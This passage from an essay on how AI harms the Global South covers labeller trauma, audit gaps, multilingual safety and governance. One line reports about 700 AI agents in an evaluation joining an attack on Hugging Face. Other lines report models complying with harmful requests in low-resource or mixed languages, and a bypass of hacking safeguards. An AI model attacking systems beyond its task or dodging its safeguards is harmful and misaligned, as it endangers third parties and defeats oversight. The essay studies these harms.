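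Sama responded that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that it offered counselling. Workers told Perrigo that the counselling was rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that classifying harmful material was necessary to keep it out of training data. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

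Four interviews are enough to establish that the work harmed people, but they can't show what share of Sama's labellers it harmed.

### Lawsuits and layoffs

Most of the later court cases come from people in a related job, content moderators, who decide whether posts on Facebook and similar platforms should be removed. They see much the same material, and in Nairobi many had the same employer, but their injuries are evidence mainly about social media, and about AI only by analogy.

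About 185 moderators sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over a mass dismissal and asked for $1.6 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost on appeal in September 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The judges decided only where the moderators could sue, not whether Meta had done anything wrong. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a further ruling, which delayed the trial, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026). The court sided with 187 moderators, according to an undated headline in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, but it is unclear from the headline whether that was a final judgment.

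A 2024 lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026). People who join a lawsuit are likely to be worse affected than colleagues who don't, so the figure can't show how common these conditions were across the whole workforce.

The newest evidence on AI training itself comes from *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), for which Arends interviewed a Kenyan woman on Sama's night shift. Sama supplied people to train Meta's AI systems, including the one in Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. She worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. while one program logged her attendance and Meta's system recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks.

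Meta had paused its work with Sama in March, after allegations that workers had to view private footage from the glasses, some of it filmed in bathrooms. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed an investigation on 31 March (HapaKenya, 2026). In April Meta ended the contract, and Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November Sama was selling its assets and winding down, according to a letter to creditors (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

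Sama's collapse makes it more important to settle whether Meta is liable. If only the contractor is responsible, workers who prove their injuries may receive little compensation. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing for this reason.

### Are these good jobs by local standards?

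Defenders of outsourcing say the pay should be compared with other jobs in Nairobi, not with salaries in San Francisco. Perrigo's 2023 investigation allows a rough comparison. Kenya had no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour before tax. After tax, Sama's lowest-paid labellers earned slightly less than that and its best-paid earned more. Pay was therefore close to the legal minimum for ordinary office work, although the labellers had to read about child abuse. On these figures, the jobs were not well paid even by local standards if the risk to workers' health is taken into account.

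These jobs may still have been better than the alternatives. The loss of more than a thousand of them at short notice is a serious harm mainly because many of the workers had nothing better to go to. Kenya's government seems to see it this way. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side. So the evidence for the burden claim is stronger on injury and insecurity than on pay.

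### Minerals, electricity and water

The physical burdens of AI are unequal in a different way, because most of its electricity and cooling water comes from supplies in the United States, China and Europe. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that those three places accounted for about 85% of it. The United Nations panel puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Mining is closer to what the critics describe. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined about three quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, but most cobalt goes into batteries, and AI accounts for little of the demand. The panel says that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on the South and that researchers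 have neglected the mineral supply chains, but it measures neither the harm nor AI's share.

### Fewer than twenty audits

Someone has to examine a deployed system to find out whether it harms people. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report finding fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by comparison, has 524 firms selling AI assurance, which includes audits and related checks.

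Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, but their count is probably a little low, since *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) audited YouTube's search results for COVID-19 misinformation in South Africa and the United States. A few more such studies would not change the overall finding much.

Two civil society groups in Buenos Aires brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system. The law allowed the system to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered experts found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The system was declared unconstitutional. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the state of Telangana but could not get access to it.

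Galdon Clavell and Magaard work at Eticas, an auditing organisation, and they report four faults that they say recur in its own evaluations:

- The system predicts something easy to measure in place of what officials care about.
- Its advertised accuracy falls apart when the event is rare.
- It scores people of a kind absent from its training data.
- Its bias survives when developers remove sensitive details such as ethnicity.

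All four appeared in a single system, which scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country so that welfare offices can decide whom to help. It predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families, because that was easiest to forecast, although its makers described it as predicting danger to the child. Its training data included no 16- or 17-year-olds, but it scored them every month. It gave Indigenous children higher risk scores than others, although it had no field for ethnicity. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

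This is detailed evidence about one important system, but much weaker evidence that the four faults are common across the South, since Eticas did not choose its cases at random. The faults also occur outside the South. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the American company Epic, that outside investigators found to be less accurate than reported and prone to false alarms.

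### Why rare events defeat accurate predictors

An example with invented numbers shows the second fault most clearly. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 children, 100 of whom will come to serious harm. It flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Will be harmed | Will not be harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

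The tool is right about 9,495 children, so its maker can advertise 95% accuracy, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate and would find no child in danger. Only 90 of the 585 flagged children, or 15%, are in danger, so a caseworker who visits them all will waste most of the visits.

In the real child welfare system the event was rarer still, at about 3 in 1,000. The system's headline score was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that if you pick one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model ranks the first as riskier 94% of the time. At the cut-off officials used, it flagged 73% of the children later separated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a caseworker who reads 0.94 as "94 percent accurate" may wrongly ignore a child without an alert.

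This measure does not depend on how common the event is, so they aren't quite right to blame rarity for inflating the score. Rarity instead raises the share of alerts that are false. The system flagged the riskiest 5%, so among 10,000 children it would flag 500, including about 22 of the 30 who were later separated. More than 95% of its alerts would then be false.

### Robot Laura

Eticas published its audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The system reads a patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as oxygen saturation and blood pressure, over 24 hours. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, and analysed 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

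The system predicted far more deaths than occurred. It predicted death in hospital for 31.2% of men, of whom 17.4% died, and for 26.2% of women, of whom 12.3% died. Its makers accepted false alarms so that it would miss fewer dying patients, and it missed only 5% to 6% of them.

It worked worst for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alarms for men were correct, compared with 39% for women. It was also more likely to miss women of that age who were in danger. The auditors advised the developer to warn hospital staff about this and to test a new cut-off.

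The developer supplied the records, all from one hospital, so the figures may not hold in the other 39. The audit measured prediction errors and did not establish whether any woman died because a nurse trusted the system. But it shows that an outside team can find a specific, correctable danger in a deployed medical system in the South at modest cost.

### Is the problem money?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the South lacks audits because nobody pays for them. Every Eticas audit there took place because a development bank or aid agency chose to fund it. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know of none that requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They argue that skilled auditors would appear once someone paid for the work.

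Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors, so both have an interest in this conclusion. Their cases also point to other obstacles. Amnesty lacked access rather than money, and the funder of the child welfare audit kept it private. They partly allow for this by asking funders to require publication in the contract, before anyone knows what an audit will find. Money looks necessary, but it would achieve little without legal rights to inspect a system and publish the results.

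Without audits, courts have to deal with some of the worst allegations. Gathimba describes a Kenyan case in which two Ethiopians and a legal institute accuse Meta's algorithms of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war. The father of one of the Ethiopians, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. It is hard to prove that the ranking algorithm helped cause his death, and an independent audit of what the algorithm promoted would have been the obvious evidence.

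### Safety in other languages

Experiments on language models provide the clearest quantitative evidence. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers can test whether it still refuses when the requests are in another language. Low-resource languages matter most here. They have little digital text for training and testing models, even if tens of millions of people speak them.

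Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise several experiments that they and their colleagues carried out in 2025. One tested open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families on 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models gave far more unsafe answers in the low-resource languages.

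Another experiment tested mixed language, such as the blend of Hindi and English that many Indians use every day. Models complied with about 9% of harmful requests in English and about 69% in mixed language, and with more than 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. The summary does not give the number of prompts or break the results down by model, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for any particular product. The models also failed on mixed language written by ordinary users, so the failures are less likely to be an artefact of the test.

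*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 test of GPT-4 in 19 languages. The model produced harmful content in response to 1% of prompts in English, 28% in Kamba, 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo. It followed ordinary instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and nearly always in English. In one example, it refused to answer a question in Javanese about the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66, but answered the same question in English. Speakers of low-resource languages can therefore get weaker protection and worse service than English speakers.

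Lucas and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward models that stand in for human raters. In low-resource languages, these models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, so training on their ratings can't teach a model much about safety. Of the 207 safety studies Lucas and colleagues reviewed, only 18 meaningfully tested low-resource languages. They searched only English-language publications and may have missed some studies, but their count is still the most direct support for the coverage claim.

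The gap can be reduced. Banerjee and colleagues report that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, made it safer in all ten languages without reducing its general ability. A separate correction recovered about 80% of the safety lost when languages were mixed.

It is less clear whether newer models have closed the gap by themselves. Lucas and colleagues open by saying that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, but they cite a 2024 study that predates GPT-5. The United Nations panel cites recent research showing that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". That finding concerns general performance, and a model may improve at refusing dangerous requests without becoming equally fluent. None of these safety experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so they do not show how large the gap is now.

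### From bad answers to injured people

The panel's medical examples suggest how poor performance could hurt someone. The mistranslation of antibiotics that Orembo cites occurred in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Tigrinya machine translation has also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. The panel warns that such errors can be life-threatening, and that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless developers adapt and test it for the local language and culture. The panel does not say how often the errors occur or identify a patient harmed by one.

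It also reports success where those conditions were met. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and an existing network of clinics made sure patients got treatment. Without the clinics, the same software would have detected the disease, but patients could have gone blind for lack of treatment. This supports Orembo's point that much of the danger lies in the setting, and the same is true of the benefits.

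The panel concludes that the South is disproportionately exposed to harm from AI because it relies on foreign software, has less capacity to recover from attacks and scams, and is poorly represented in training data. These are mostly reasons to expect more harm, not measurements of it. One exception is an estimate that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 Southern countries into sexualised deepfakes. The panel gives no comparable figure for Northern countries, and it acknowledges that most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places.

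## Does concern about catastrophic AI risk work against the Global South?

AI can injure a data labeller in Nairobi or produce a wrong assessment of a patient in Brazil whether or not anyone in London worries about extinction. Critics who blame that worry for harm to the South therefore have to show that it makes things worse there, either by distracting from present harms or by leading to rules that restrict Southern countries' access to AI and their choices about it.

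### The headline experiments

The most direct test of distraction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so the groups saw different content in similar prose. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

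| Study (2024) | Participants | How existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the United States | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May | 1,500 in the United States, 1,500 in Britain | Likelihood up 0.36 and impact down 0.42 on 10-point scales, neither significant after correction |
| June | 4,800 in the United States | Capability up 0.12 on a 5-point scale, likelihood up 0.07 and impact up 0.11 on 10-point scales, none significant after correction |

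The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The headlines did make readers more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but readers still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

One result fits the distraction claim. In the May study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger June study did not replicate this result. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely. However, the June study had no British participants, so the effect could still be confined to Britain.

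None of the participants in these experiments lived in the Global South, and they read only five headlines, which is very different from following years of summits and news coverage. Participants could also express concern about every risk at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a ministry with two AI specialists has to choose which risks to work on.

Campaigners complain instead that warnings of extinction don't work very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to be diverting the general public's attention in the way critics fear.

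### Money, searches and official time

Some evidence about institutions comes from 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and a series of public warnings put existential risk on front pages. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring's warnings than before them. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against bias, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

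The Bletchley summit, however, suggests that concern about catastrophic risk can work against the Global South. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. Its organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable for a country with working regulators, but less so for one without them.

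None of this shows what would have happened without concern about catastrophic risk. Grants for work on present harms can grow and still be smaller than they would have been. Similarly, ethics has kept its share of papers at the main conferences even as safety papers have overtaken ethics papers, but that share might otherwise have been larger. The American grants are also weak evidence about Southern concerns, since a foundation can spend more on bias in the United States and nothing on data labour in Kenya. A better test would be whether funders and ministries that handle both catastrophic risk and present harms cut one when they expanded the other.

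There is a little evidence on where the safety field looks for staff. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, cite a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, which they call by far the field's leading grant-maker. Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in American, European, British or Chinese policy for its AI governance posts. This supports the coverage claim more than the distraction claim.

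### Why Southern governments might matter

Abungu, Malonza and Adan belong to the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, and their complaint is almost the reverse of the distraction claim. They think too few people working on catastrophic risk have considered what Southern governments could do about it. They make four claims:

- Some Southern countries could host the computers that train dangerous models. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
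- If human ratings remain important in training, countries where companies hire many raters gain some influence over how they build models.
- Developers in these countries can adapt powerful models that others have released openly, and might produce a dangerous one.
- Southern governments have shaped international rules on climate change and intellectual property, and could do the same for AI.

The first two claims look weaker than they did in 2023, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power in large AI clusters and developers are replacing some human ratings with automatic feedback. The third looks stronger, because capable open models are now common and the Indian company Sarvam has released one with 105 billion parameters. The influence described in the fourth could be used for or against safety rules. Abungu and his co-authors raise the possibility that Southern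 governments could use it to oppose those rules if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development.

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) appeal to those countries' self-interest. They define "highly capable" systems as those that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expect such systems to hurt poorer countries in six ways: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, deeper cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values, possibly to the point of extinction.

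Their economic argument applies even if humans keep control of AI. Many Southern countries have grown by exporting goods and services made with cheap labour. If software can do telemarketing or IT support for less, Northern firms can bring that work home, and robots may later do the same to factory work. The exporting countries then lose income, while the profits go to the countries that own the AI. This is a forecast, and cheap AI could also help places that are short of doctors and teachers. Still, the argument gives people who care only about global inequality a reason to care what the frontier laboratories build next.

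Abungu and colleagues concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up most of these governments' attention and distract them from future problems.

The African safety agenda by Segun and colleagues treats the two together. They warn that armed groups such as Boko Haram could use open models to hide their identities, or seize AI-enabled weapons when they overrun a military base. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states measured. Their five-point plan calls for a safety institute, policy centred on the rights of the most vulnerable, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum.

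Loss of control used to be the weakest part of this case, but it is now harder to call that danger merely speculative. According to the evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### How large is a catastrophe?

Companies and legislators define catastrophic harm partly in dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while laws in California and New York set their dollar threshold at $1 billion. These amounts are fixed regardless of the size of the economy harmed. A loss of $1 billion is 5% of a $20 billion economy but about 0.003% of a $30 trillion one.

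*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. The economic threshold therefore varies with the size of the economy. In the paper's example, a $200 billion disaster would equal about 150% of Kenya's annual output and probably require decades of international help. The same loss would equal only about 6% of Britain's output, which Britain could cover from reserves and borrowing. For São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the threshold would be about $40 million.

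To count as severe, a risk must meet two further conditions. The first is a "but-for" test: the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. If a local conflict would have killed dozens of people, but AI-written incitement spread it until thousands died, the harm would qualify even though AI did not start the conflict. The second is suddenness. Ireri and colleagues mean harm that builds up over months, and they also count hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks. A system that killed 1,000 people over a decade would not meet the definition.

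Like Singh and Vale, they separate the hazard from a society's vulnerability and exposure. Their example is the malaria eradication campaign that began in 1955. The disease was the same everywhere, but a method that succeeded in other regions failed in much of Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed. In one of their AI cases, a human supervisor who is supposed to stop an AI agent loses the internet connection. A safety test that assumes steady power and bandwidth would miss this, so they recommend designs that fail safely when nobody is watching.

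The financial threshold of 5% of GDP is more than $1 trillion in the largest economies, several times the companies' figure, while in the smallest a single large fraud might meet it. The required number of deaths is the same for every country, whatever its size. The requirement that harm be sudden excludes most of what critics of the safety agenda complain about, including welfare systems that wrongly turn people away year after year. Ireri and colleagues accept this exclusion because they want to concentrate scarce resources on the most extreme cases.

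They also conclude that AI probably would not go wrong in a distinctively African way. A model that learns to exploit a badly chosen goal will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African languages and conditions are more likely to expose faults that testing elsewhere has missed than to cause distinctively African ones. The argument is theoretical and is not based on experiments. If it is right, research on controlling AI also protects Africans, and testing in Africa could find problems that matter to everyone.

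Okolo, one of the nine authors, has elsewhere criticised the preference for abstract future scenarios. Northern institutions support both this work and that of the critics. British and Canadian public money paid for part of the taxonomy, and a Canadian think tank published the 2024 paper.

### Washington withdraws two models

Even a well-founded fear can lead to rules that hurt poorer countries. Export controls require sellers to get a licence before sending an item abroad. In a restricted release, a company offers a new model only to chosen customers. A slowdown delays the next generation of models for everyone. It could preserve the leaders' advantage if they kept what they had and newcomers needed permission to catch up, but it could also give newcomers time to do so.

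On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the safeguards that blocked the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

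The department had never treated remote use of a model as an export, and its published guidance suggested that it wasn't one. The department cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could gain access, but applied the rule to all foreigners. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

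Safety was only part of the reason for the order. Safety researchers commonly worry about bypasses that expose hacking tools, but the order's legal grounds were national security. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as punishment, since the Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic said it favoured the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The order cut off London as completely as Lagos, so it is poor evidence of a policy aimed at the Global South.

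The exemption is better evidence for the control claim. Hospitals and power companies in Nairobi and Dhaka also face hackers, but the government let American organisations use the model first. Staged release may be sensible when a model can find unknown security flaws, because it gives defenders time to repair them, but countries left out of the first stage get less of that protection.

In India the order strengthened an existing campaign for home-grown AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the day before, Tata Consultancy Services had announced plans to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a national fund of about $5 billion a year. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India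 to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. The investor Hemant Mohapatra replied that talent and computing power mattered more than capital.

Vembu's alternative is already popular. Fortune (2026) reports that many developing countries favour Chinese open models for their balance of price and performance. Once users have downloaded a model, Washington can't cut them off from it, but nobody can withdraw it if it proves dangerous either. Clumsy controls that push countries towards such models could therefore leave the world with less oversight of AI.

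### Six governments at the United Nations

By September the argument had moved to the UN General Assembly. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the speeches, in which the Southern governments disagreed sharply.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's government was more dismissive of caution. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that AI could serve war as well as health and farming. Nigeria also has the highest score in Africa for rules that protect people from AI, so its government is unlikely to object to all regulation.

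Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected more broadly to governments having power over innovators, whereas Nigeria objected to losing a chance to develop. Milei promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to build its own models and decide how to use them.

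Barbados and the Democratic Republic of Congo asked for a larger share in decisions about AI and in its benefits. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, which could still be strict. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the UN's dialogue on AI and a proposed fund for building skills and capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which her country mines.

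Finland and Norway had just launched a call for control of frontier models, including tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards. They also suggested exploring a new international institution. Norway counted 22 leaders in support at the launch, but it is unclear from that figure alone whether any were from the South. Little in the proposal conflicts with what Mottley or Dar said, but their support would probably depend on who ran the institution and whether a country without a frontier laboratory had a vote.

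### Unsafe imports and sovereignty

Arguments about access tend to treat AI as something valuable that cautious foreigners withhold. Segun and colleagues define technological sovereignty as Africa's control over its own digital infrastructure, and by that definition importing an unsafe system also reduces sovereignty. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a model behind such tools began giving dangerous advice, a health ministry without its own experts might not notice. The ministry could stop using the tools, but if the clinics had come to depend on them, the disruption would be much the same as if the US government had cut off access.

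Southern civil society groups have taken up this side of the argument. Before the UN dialogue in Geneva, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance published their demands in *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The two networks have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. They want an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and public computing facilities that researchers in poorer countries could use. They also want to adopt the climate diplomacy principle that all countries share a duty but rich ones carry more of it.

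These groups want restrictions as well as access. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that they want a worldwide moratorium on remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want developers to follow the precautionary principle, which favours holding back from an activity that might cause serious harm, even before the harm is proven. The moratorium concerns particular uses, but the principle could also apply to training frontier models. On that point, the groups' position is closer to the Finnish–Norwegian call than to Nigeria's speech.

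The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for regional centres to test systems before governments use them in health, welfare or policing, and for developers to publish failure rates by language and gender. The alliance worries that making national rules compatible could leave poorer countries with weaker safeguards. It also wants any moratorium to cover cross-border sales and transfers, so that a company cannot take a system banned in one country and test it on people in another with weaker laws.
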